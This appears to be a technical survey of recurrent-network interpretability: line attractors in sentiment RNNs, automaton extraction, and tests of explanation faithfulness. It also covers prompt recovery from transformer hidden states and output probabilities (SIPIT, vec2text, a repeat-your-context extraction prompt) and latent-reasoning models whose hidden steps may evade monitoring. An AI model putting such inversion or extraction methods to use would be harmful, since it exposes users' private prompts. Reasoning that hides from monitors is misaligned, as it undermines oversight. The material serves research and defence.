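In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how the hidden state moves instead of dividing up the output. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, another gated design and plain recurrent networks on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM for Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words. Plots of its individual units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its states.

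The first step was to find fixed points, states that the update $F$ leaves almost unchanged when the input is zero. Starting from states that the network visits while reading reviews, they adjusted $h$ to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N} \lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

They found about 500 such points, which lay along a single, nearly straight curve that ran in the direction of the output weights. A state's position along the curve therefore corresponded to the current prediction, from very negative at one end to very positive at the other. When the network received no input, its state moved close to a fixed point within a few steps and stayed there.

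The second step was to replace the update near a fixed point $h^*$ with its best linear approximation:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_{rec}(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{inp}\, x_t$$

The matrices $J_{rec}$ and $J_{inp}$ contain the slopes of the update with respect to the old state and the input. In this approximation, each word has its own separate effect on the final state. For a word that comes $k$ steps before the end, the effect is

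$$J_{rec}^k J_{inp}\, x = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a \left( \ell_a^T J_{inp}\, x \right)$$

Each term describes one direction $r_a$ in which the state can change. The bracket measures how far the word pushes the state in that direction. Each later step multiplies the push by the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$, shrinking it to 37% of its original size after $1/|\ln|\lambda_a||$ tokens.

In most directions, a word's effect on the state decayed quickly. The time constant was about 1,000 tokens in the slowest direction and about 100 in the next two, so a word 175 tokens before the end keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction and 17% in the next two. The slowest direction ran along the line of fixed points. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along this line, while neutral words hardly moved it.

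The network thus mostly adds up positive and negative words. The state's position on the line is the running total, and the output weights turn it into a prediction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism in nearly all their networks, although one plain recurrent network also had an unstable oscillation.

### How much of the accuracy the simple account explains

The linear approximation is good for a single step, with an error of around 10% in the next state. Over a whole review the errors build up, and an LSTM that uses the approximation at every step classifies "much worse" than the original, though Maheswaranathan and colleagues give no figure. The approximation shows what the network does near each point, but it can't replace the network.

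The table gives test accuracies for the trained networks and for a classifier that only adds up fixed word weights.

| Reviews | Word weights only | Plain recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB films | 88.5% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford film sentences | 79.7% | 78.1% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

On the two film datasets, the recurrent networks did barely better than adding up words, or did worse. On Yelp, the gated networks did about two percentage points better, which a running total that ignores word order cannot explain.

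Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, traced this difference to words such as "not" and "extremely". These words push the state off the line, where the slopes in $J_{inp}$ are different, so the next word has a different effect. After "not", positive words raise the total less or lower it, and negative words lower it less or raise it. The effect of "not" fades as the state drifts back to the line over 5 to 10 tokens. This change in a word's effect depends on the non-linearity, because with a linear update the slopes would be the same everywhere.

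Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in these sideways pushes. To test whether the network depends on them, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo ran it again and, after every word, removed the part of the state that lay in the few main sideways directions. The network then treated "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much like "awesome", but still added up sentiment as before. Its accuracy on the test reviews fell about as far as when they shuffled the words. Removing randomly chosen directions made almost no difference.

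They also found that the network's starting state lies off the line, in a position that strengthens the effect of the words that follow, as "extremely" does. Words near the end of a review also count for more, because a sentiment word's effect starts large and shrinks to a lasting level over about 50 tokens, and the review ends before the effects of the last words have finished shrinking.

Finally, they added these effects to the simple classifier, in which one can still read every number. Each word kept its fixed weight and received three additional weights, which apply after any of 400 modifier words and fade exponentially with distance from the modifier. They also treated the beginning and end of each review specially. The classifier reached 95.63% on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for fixed weights and 95.84% for the GRU, so it recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage.

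This explanation doesn't depend on whether a review can be recovered from the final state. The position on the line is a single number, and many reviews lead to the same one. Most other traces of a word fade within a few tokens. They might still be present in the last digits of the state, but neither team tried to decode them.

The account also applies to more than two labels. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks sorting news articles into three categories keep their totals in a flat triangle, with one corner per category. For $N$ unordered categories, the network needs $N-1$ dimensions, because only the differences between the totals affect the answer. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to networks that classify what a user wants.

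### Extracting an automaton by asking questions

A running total can take any value on a line, but some tasks need only a few separate states. For these tasks, one can try replacing the network with a finite-state machine, also called an automaton.

Older methods divided the space of hidden states into cells and treated each cell as one state of the automaton. Even with only two intervals per unit, a 50-unit network has $2^{50}$ cells. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead uses Angluin's L\* algorithm, which learns an automaton from two types of question. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be checked by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings, which is probably infeasible to answer exactly.

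To approximate the answer, Weiss and colleagues also keep a rough division of the hidden states, which starts as a single cell. They compare the automaton that this division implies with the one that L\* proposes. When the two automata disagree on a string, Weiss and colleagues run the network on it. If the L\* automaton is wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample. If the division is wrong, they split one of its cells and compare again.

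This method recovered the correct automaton from GRUs trained on seven small benchmark languages, in under two seconds each. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later extracted faithful automata for the same languages by instead merging states that behave alike.

The counterexamples were useful even when extraction failed. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. After 400 seconds, they still had no small automaton that matched the network. Its behaviour was much more complicated than the rule it was supposed to learn, and testing had not revealed this.

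### From hidden states to a Python program

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned recurrent networks into readable programs. They searched for the smallest network that solves a task perfectly, simplified its weights, and grouped its hidden states into clusters. They then tried to label the clusters with bits or whole numbers. In one dimension, for example, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states were labelled, they wrote the update as a table of inputs and outputs and searched for the shortest formula that fit it.

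In a network that adds two binary numbers, the 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to output and the digit to carry. As with the bracket counter that Foerster and colleagues analyzed, this explains the network completely, although the state no longer contains the numbers it has added.

The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the method failed on the other 30 even though a network had learned each of them perfectly. They had also made the networks as small as possible, an advantage that people explaining an existing network don't have.

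### Kolen's objection

Long before these methods, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can produce a machine that the network doesn't implement. Two hidden states count as the same state of a machine only if they lead to the same outputs for every future input, and nearby states may not. Kolen's example is a tanh network with three units and no input, which outputs A or B depending on the sign of its first unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps some of them gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. States in the same cell of such a space eventually separate, however finely one divides it.

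He also argued that the result depends on the observer. For example, someone might watch a dot on a spinning wheel and record at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly equal length. The records from wheels of all speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because it would have to count runs of any length. If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, the language moves up another level in the standard hierarchy of complexity.

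L\* avoids part of this problem because it adds a state only when some string reveals a difference in the network's behavior, so the states don't depend on where a researcher draws the boundaries. The sentiment networks are also far from chaotic, since differences between states shrink in nearly all directions. But a milder version of Kolen's point still applies to them. An automaton for a running total would have to cut the line into segments, and the number of segments would depend more on the researcher's choice than on the network.

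This matters when the machine is meant to explain the network, though Kolen accepted that it doesn't matter to someone who wants a working machine and plans to discard the network.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

There is still no agreed test of whether an explanation is accurate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists validating explanations among the field's unsolved problems. Judging by eye is unreliable because, as Arras and colleagues point out, an explanation can look wrong if either the explanation method or the classifier is bad. For example, an accurate explanation of the email network would look absurd to anyone who assumed that the network checks for an @ sign.

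One way to test an explanation method is to scramble the network's weights and check that the explanation changes, since an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. Another is to use a task with a known answer, such as subtraction, or predicting whether a verb is singular or plural, where the subject should be the most relevant word. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses the verb task. A method that fails these tests is suspect, but one that passes can still fail on a harder task.

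Interventions test a particular explanation directly. Removing the sideways directions from the sentiment network is a good example, because the explanation predicted which ability would disappear and which would remain, and the random directions served as a control. Counterexample search, another kind of direct test, looks for inputs where the network's output differs from the explanation's prediction. A random sample of ordinary inputs may contain none.

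The improved word-weight classifier has not been tested this way. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared its overall accuracy with the GRU's, but not its individual predictions. It is wrong on 4.4% of the Yelp reviews and the GRU on 4.2%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from about 0.2% to 8.6% of the reviews. If the classifier also made the same mistakes as the GRU, that would be much better evidence than similar accuracy that both work in the same way.

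## Recovering exact prompts from language models

People could explain the sentiment networks without recovering the reviews. Anyone who has a language model's weights and hidden states can often recover the prompt word for word, but still doesn't know how the model computed its answer.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector for every token and update all of these vectors in each layer. Attention, one part of a layer, gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position, called the last-token state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this state almost surely differs between any two prompts.

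### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The proof holds two prompts fixed and varies the weights. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-token state for prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The squared distance between the states of two prompts,

$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

is zero wherever the prompts collide.

A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials, division by positive numbers and smooth squashing functions. These are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Combinations of analytic functions are also analytic, so $D$ is analytic in the weights. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as isolated points on a line. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution are in such a set with probability zero.

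For example, suppose the one-unit network from the first section has the update $h_t = \tanh(a\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. The inputs 1, 0 lead to $\tanh(0.762a)$, and the inputs 0, 1 lead to $\tanh(1)$. The two sequences reach the same state only when $a$ is about 1.313, and a random $a$ has zero probability of equaling that value exactly.

The smoothness of the activation function matters here. ReLU, an older alternative to tanh, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a unit that computes $\max(0, ax)$ gives 0 for both $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ whenever $a$ is negative. A random weight could therefore easily cause a collision. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use analytic functions instead.

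The proof must still show that $D$ is not zero everywhere, because in some networks it is. In the one-unit parity network without biases, the state after inputs 0, 1 is $W_1W_0h_0$ and the state after inputs 1, 0 is $W_0W_1h_0$. These are equal for every choice of weights.

For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues constructed a transformer parameter setting that separates them. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, the setting switches off all the layers, so the last-token state is just the token's vector plus a position vector. If they differ only earlier, the setting makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy information about the token there. One such setting is enough to show that the pair collides only on a set of parameters with measure zero. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the collision sets for all pairs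 together still have measure zero.

Training could undo this only by moving a whole region of weights onto the collision set. A step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The determinant of this map's matrix of slopes measures how much the step expands or shrinks a small volume around $\theta$. The determinant is also analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues calculated that it is positive when all the weights are zero, so it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening it. The weights therefore still avoid the collision set with probability one after any finite number of steps.

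In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the result to every layer and argued that it also covers Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The argument does not address gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in practice.

### Searching for collisions

Even if the probability that two prompts produce the same state is zero, their states may be too close for a computer to distinguish. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code through six models, and compared all 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

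| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs were mostly pieces of code that differed only by blank lines at the end. A second test added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again there were no collisions. With Gemma 3's vocabulary, this meant comparing about 343 billion pairs.

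According to a commentary on Lozeve's website, the test is "not very significant" because it covers only a small part of the possible prompts and uses a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but it can still serve as a sanity check on the theory. The distances in the table grow with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues took as a sign that later layers separate prompts more sharply. However, Von Strauss found similar growth in other models, and it mostly disappeared after adjusting for the increasing length of the vectors.

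Von Strauss also calculated how much error can be added to the states before any two could coincide. If the closest two are a distance $m$ apart, all the states stay distinct as long as each moves by less than $m/2$. For states with $d$ entries, rounding to steps smaller than $m/\sqrt{d}$ therefore keeps them distinct. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per state, so a distance of 0.620 allows steps of just under 0.01.

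Von Strauss found no collisions among the tested prompts after rounding the hidden states of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, but found a modest number, mostly in later layers, after rounding to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit precision, but they had rounded the weights rather than the hidden states.

At any fixed precision, some prompts must share a last-token state once prompts are long enough, whatever the model's weights are. In Llama 3.1 8B, a last-token state with 16 bits per entry can hold at most about 3,900 random tokens, while the model accepts prompts of about 128,000. Nearly all possible prompts longer than 3,900 tokens are gibberish, so the texts people actually write could still all have different states.

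### Guessing the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt using the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT can therefore find the next one by trying tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the hidden state at that position.

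The one-unit network can stand in for a transformer here, because its states also depend only on earlier inputs. Let the vocabulary be a, b and c, with input values −1, 0 and 1, and let the update be $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Suppose someone observes the states 0.762, −0.551 and −0.269:

| Position | Known so far | State if a | State if b | State if c | Observed | Token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
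| 1 | nothing | −0.762 | 0.000 | 0.762 | 0.762 | c |
| 2 | c | −0.551 | 0.363 | 0.881 | −0.551 | a |
| 3 | c, a | −0.855 | −0.269 | 0.620 | −0.269 | b |

The prompt was "cab", and finding it one position at a time took at most nine tests, three for each position. Trying whole prompts could have taken 27. For a prompt of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, searching by position takes at most about a million tests, while trying whole prompts could take about $10^{94}$.

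The saving depends on a state at every position, because the search uses each state to confirm a token before moving on. If only a transformer's last-token state is available, there is no direct way to check a partial guess, and Nikolaou and colleagues left that case open.

SIPIT also avoids testing most of the vocabulary. It replaces the unknown token's vector with an adjustable one, uses gradients to bring the resulting state closer to the observed state, and tries the tokens nearest to the adjusted vector first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour for testing tokens in random order. It also recovered every ten-token prompt in a test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

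In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski studied a variant that keeps adjusting the vector and chooses a real token only at the end. It made far fewer mistakes with the larger search described in the first section. They attribute the improvement to testing more candidate tokens, although doubling the optimisation steps alone raised the success rate to about 84% in a separate test.

The search failed most often on ordinary words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their vectors lie close to many others, so a small error leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information. SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token, while the other method took 18 to 31.

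The variant does let researchers check whether a recovery succeeded without seeing the original prompt. After choosing each token, it measures how closely that token reproduces the observed state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger when any token was wrong than when all were correct.

This matters for privacy when a company stores hidden states, or when a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the results to a server. Both teams conclude that hidden states need the same protection as the text.

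### Recovering text from a single vector

Other methods train a second model to guess the text from a single vector. Many search engines represent each document with a sentence embedding, a single vector trained so that related texts have similar vectors. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, published by John Morris and co-authors in 2023, introduced vec2text, which recovers text from such embeddings. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, a trained model guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the target, corrects the text and repeats the process. Another 2023 method, by Haoran Li and co-authors, generates the text directly from the embedding.

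These results count against Ferrone and Zanzotto's argument from training, since nobody had trained the embeddings to make the text recoverable. The test is imperfect, though, because training embeddings to keep unrelated texts apart somewhat favors embeddings that preserve details.

A model's output probabilities also reveal the last-token state. The model multiplies a rescaled version of this state, $h$, by a matrix with one row $w_i$ for each token, then applies softmax. Subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities removes the normalisation:

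$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h$$

Each difference is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. With enough differences, one can solve for $h$ if the matrix is known. Even without the matrix, the differences give a linear transformation of $h$.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a model to reconstruct prompts from these differences. If the target model has thousands of entries per state, they need only a few thousand probabilities instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. They can also use probabilities from many steps of the target model's answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts they recovered exactly. Of the three test sets, only the instructions resembled the training data.

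| Model | Answer tokens used | Instructions | Coding requests | Conversation prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 27.0% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 | 32 | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 32 | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

The rows with one answer token come close to the case that Nikolaou and colleagues left open, because the first set of probabilities contains little more than the last-token state. The theorem implies that this state almost surely determines the prompt, yet the trained reader recovered only about a quarter of the instructions and less than a tenth of the other prompts. A better reader might recover many more prompts. Later steps help because some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only after the answer has begun.

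A simpler attack, asking the model to repeat its context, sometimes works better. Llama 2 tends to repeat its context before it is trained as a chatbot, and the best of several such requests recovered 62% of the coding prompts and 65% of the conversation prompts. Nazir and colleagues recovered none of these prompts from Llama 2 Chat in this way.

One can also try to recover the prompt from the generated text alone. *PTP* (2026) trains an inverse model on reversed text, so it learns to predict each token from the tokens after it. But many prompts can produce exactly the same answer, and then the text doesn't determine the prompt, however good the inverse model is.

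### Does the theorem extend to recurrent networks?

The argument seems to extend to recurrent networks with smooth updates. This is an inference from the proofs for transformers, and neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss proved it. Tanh and sigmoids are analytic, so the final state is analytic in the weights. The remaining step is to find weights that separate different sequences.

One hidden unit is enough to recover every token. For example, the tokens can have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the state starting at zero and following the update $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. As in the first section's example, one can work backwards from the final state, because the previous state contributes less than 0.5 and different tokens differ by at least 1. This works without knowing the number of tokens, because the state is zero only at the start.

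A larger tanh network can contain this unit, with all other weights set to zero. A GRU can do something similar if its gates keep only a small, fixed share of the old state. With random weights, both kinds of network should therefore almost surely map different sequences, up to any fixed length, to different final states. Extending this to trained networks would require checking the determinant condition for each design.

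*State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) proves that for any finite set of different sequences of equal length, some choice of weights makes a state-space model's states for those sequences linearly independent, which is stronger than making them different. This requires the state to have at least as many entries as there are sequences.

These arguments all assume exact arithmetic. With unlimited precision, one number can store a text of any length. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) describes a method for an alphabet of $m$ letters, which multiplies the old value by $m+1$ and adds the new letter's number. If a is 1 and b is 2, "abb" gives 1, then 5, then 17. On a real computer, a state of fixed size can hold only a limited number of bits.

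A recurrent network can lose its input long before it reaches that limit. If the difference between two states halves at every step, after about 24 steps it is too small for 32-bit numbers near 1 to represent. The theorem might still apply to the network in exact arithmetic, but no decoder could recover the difference. A transformer is less exposed to this problem because its last position can attend directly to any earlier token.

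*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a text can be recovered from the state of a trained recurrent model. The researchers ran text through Mamba with its weights frozen, copied its final state into a second Mamba, and trained the second model to reproduce the text. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, word overlap with the original scored 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

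At about 16 bits per token, 256 tokens need roughly 4,000 bits, which would fit in 125 numbers of 32 bits. Mamba's state is far larger than that, so lack of space doesn't explain these losses. Mamba may have erased the information, or the second model may have failed to learn to read it, so the scores are only a lower bound on what the state contains.

Numbers were the hardest type of word to recover. In news texts of 256 tokens, reconstructions from the smallest model left out 51% of the numbers, and those from a model with 1.4 billion parameters left out 23%. In GPT-2, however, Słowikowski and Majewski found that digits were among the easier tokens to recover. Their method could check each guess against a separate state for that position, but Hossain and colleagues had to recover everything from the final state. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba loses particular numbers because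 they are rare in its training data. They report more losses at the beginning of a sequence in their text, but more errors towards the end in the caption of their plot.

### Recoverable information may not be used

Injectivity doesn't show which information a model uses. The theorem holds for random weights, before any training, so it can't be used to tell a model that responds sensibly to a prompt from one that produces nonsense.

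In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 random passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", but the last-token states all differed. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two were 6.2 apart. The states contained information about the passages even though the passages did not change the predicted word.

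The theorem is about hidden states, which can differ even when the answers are identical. It is therefore not disproved by screenshots of different prompts leading to the same answer, which thousands of people posted online as counterexamples, according to the commentary on Lozeve's website. The commentary describes the result as fairly unsurprising, because the model maps a finite set of prompts into a space with many continuous dimensions, where it would be surprising for two prompts to share a hidden state.

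Nikolaou and colleagues don't directly address the difference between containing information and using it. They come closest when they argue that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". Their reason is that missing information cannot be why a probe fails, which is true in exact arithmetic.

But injectivity also makes successful probes less informative. If a state determines the whole prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could recover any property of the prompt from it, including those the model ignores. Sutter and colleagues' proof that unrestricted maps can match a network to almost any algorithm relies on injectivity for much the same reason. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to restrict the probe, change the state and observe the effect, or both.

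Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that learning cannot work purely by compressing the input from layer to layer, since no information is lost. This rules out compression in the strict sense, where two different states become exactly equal. A model could still shrink some differences between states until they had no practical effect on later layers.

Even a perfectly recovered prompt can omit information the model has inferred. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) gave Mamba-2 a question about the Space Needle that did not mention Seattle. A tool that translates the recurrent state into words ranked "Seattle" first in one layer, from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. Testing whether Mamba-2 relied on this information would require replacing Seattle with another city in the recurrent state and checking whether the answer changed to match.

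## Language models that reason in hidden states

When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the words also carry information back into the model. A transformer passes information up from its first layer to its last. A later position can use what earlier positions computed, but each layer receives only results from the layer below. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token, which becomes the next input. An eight-layer model would therefore have to write at least 16 tokens to carry out 132 layers of computation in sequence.

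Some recent language models can do more reasoning steps without generating text. One design feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, and another runs the state through the same few layers many times. Both repeatedly apply the same function to a hidden state, as a recurrent network does.

### Feeding a hidden state back as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". An ordinary model uses its last-token state $h_t$ to choose a token, then looks up that token's vector as the next input. In Coconut's hidden mode, $h_t$ itself is the next input. If the question ends at position $t$, the inputs are

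$$e(x_1), \dots, e(x_t),\; h_t,\; h_{t+1},\; h_{t+2}, \dots$$

where $e(x)$ is the vector of token $x$. One special marker switches the hidden mode on, and another switches the model back to writing words. Hao and colleagues mostly fixed the number of hidden steps in advance.

They started with GPT-2 and problems that came with written solutions. The model first learned to write out every step. In stage $k$ of training, hidden steps replaced the first $k$ written ones, and the model learned to continue from there. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the loss for this stage, averaged over the training problems, as

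$$-\log p\big(S^{(k+1 \dots M)} \mid h_k, x\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $S^{(k+1 \dots M)}$ are the written steps that remain. Nothing in this loss rewards $h_k$ for preserving the steps it replaced. Hidden reasoning steps are therefore trained only for a task, which is the situation that Ferrone and Zanzotto thought would make vectors unreadable.

The table gives accuracies on GSM8k, which contains school-level maths problems, and on ProsQA, where the model must link two made-up concepts through a chain of statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

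| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write out every step | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer directly | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, a filler token for each hidden step | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the maths problems, Coconut gave two thirds as much improvement as written reasoning, while generating about a third as many tokens. Filler tokens gave much less improvement, so the hidden states fed back into the model must have contributed to Coconut's improvement.

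On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning, but so did a model trained in the same stages with no hidden steps. Nearly all of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps during training.

Training with $n$ hidden steps takes $n+1$ sequential passes through the model, because each step uses the result of the previous one. Training also depends on written solutions, since the model did no better than answering directly when it skipped the training stages that use them.

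### Running the same layers many times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model from scratch. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight separate layers. Two layers, the prelude $P$, turn the text $x$ into vectors. The next four form a core block $R$, which runs $r$ times, and the last two, the coda $C$, turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

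$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The core block begins like the composition function of a recursive network. For each token, it stacks two vectors of 5,280 numbers, one from $s_{i-1}$ and one from $e$, and multiplies the stacked vector by a matrix that returns 5,280 numbers. Four transformer layers then process the result.

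Because $e$ enters at every loop, the state does not have to preserve the prompt. Geiping and colleagues included $e$ so that the final state would depend on the text rather than on the random start. When they ran the model from several random starts, its state followed similar paths.

Each training batch used a random number of loops, with an average of 32, and backpropagation went through only the last eight. Two large training runs failed before the third worked. In the first, each loop made the vectors of different tokens more alike, until every token had the same state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so 32 loops gave the same perplexity as one. Changes to the normalisation and a lower learning rate solved both problems.

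The next table compares Huginn with a version that ran the core block only once in both training and testing. The ARC challenge consists of difficult science questions, while SciQ mostly tests recall of scientific facts.

| Model | Training tokens | Loops in the test | GSM8k | ARC challenge | SciQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass | 180 billion | 1 | 1.8% | 27.0% | 73.2% |
| Huginn | 180 billion | 1 | 0.0% | 23.7% | 54.1% |
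| Huginn | 180 billion | 32 | 9.0% | 29.2% | 80.6% |
| Huginn | 800 billion | 1 | 0.0% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Huginn | 800 billion | 32 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

The rise from 0% to 34.8% on GSM8k overstates the benefit of looping, because Huginn was rarely trained to stop after one loop. The comparison with the single-pass model, which was trained on the same amount of text, is fairer. Huginn solved five times as many problems as that model, but used far more computation per token. In this test, the prompt contained worked examples and Huginn wrote out its steps, so the loops supplemented written reasoning rather than replacing it.

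Looping saves parameters and memory but not computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, scored 61.9% on the same maths test after training on five times as much text as Huginn.

The model can spend different amounts of computation on different tokens without extra training. Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop once another pass barely changed the predicted probabilities. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than questions about high-school mathematics. Stopping early only slightly lowered the model's score on a conversation test, from 5.63 with the full number of loops to 5.56.

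### Looped models in 2026

Several groups have since released looped language models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters, according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes smaller looped networks that can solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an unlooped one of the same total depth on arithmetic and reasoning. For those tasks, the number of consecutive steps seems to matter more than whether each step has its own weights.

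The most capable model that may work this way is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra would use "recurrent depth", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Sebastian Raschka called the claims about Astra's design rumours and reported that it scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this gain, if any, comes from recurrent depth.

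OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that current frontier models, including Astra, have a computation depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a Chinese translation of Raschka's article, adds that Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. His reply doesn't rule out a loop, because a model with fewer separate layers could run some of them several times and stay within that depth. But it limits how much hidden reasoning a loop could add, because the depth determines how many consecutive steps the model can take between two written tokens, whether or not the layers repeat.

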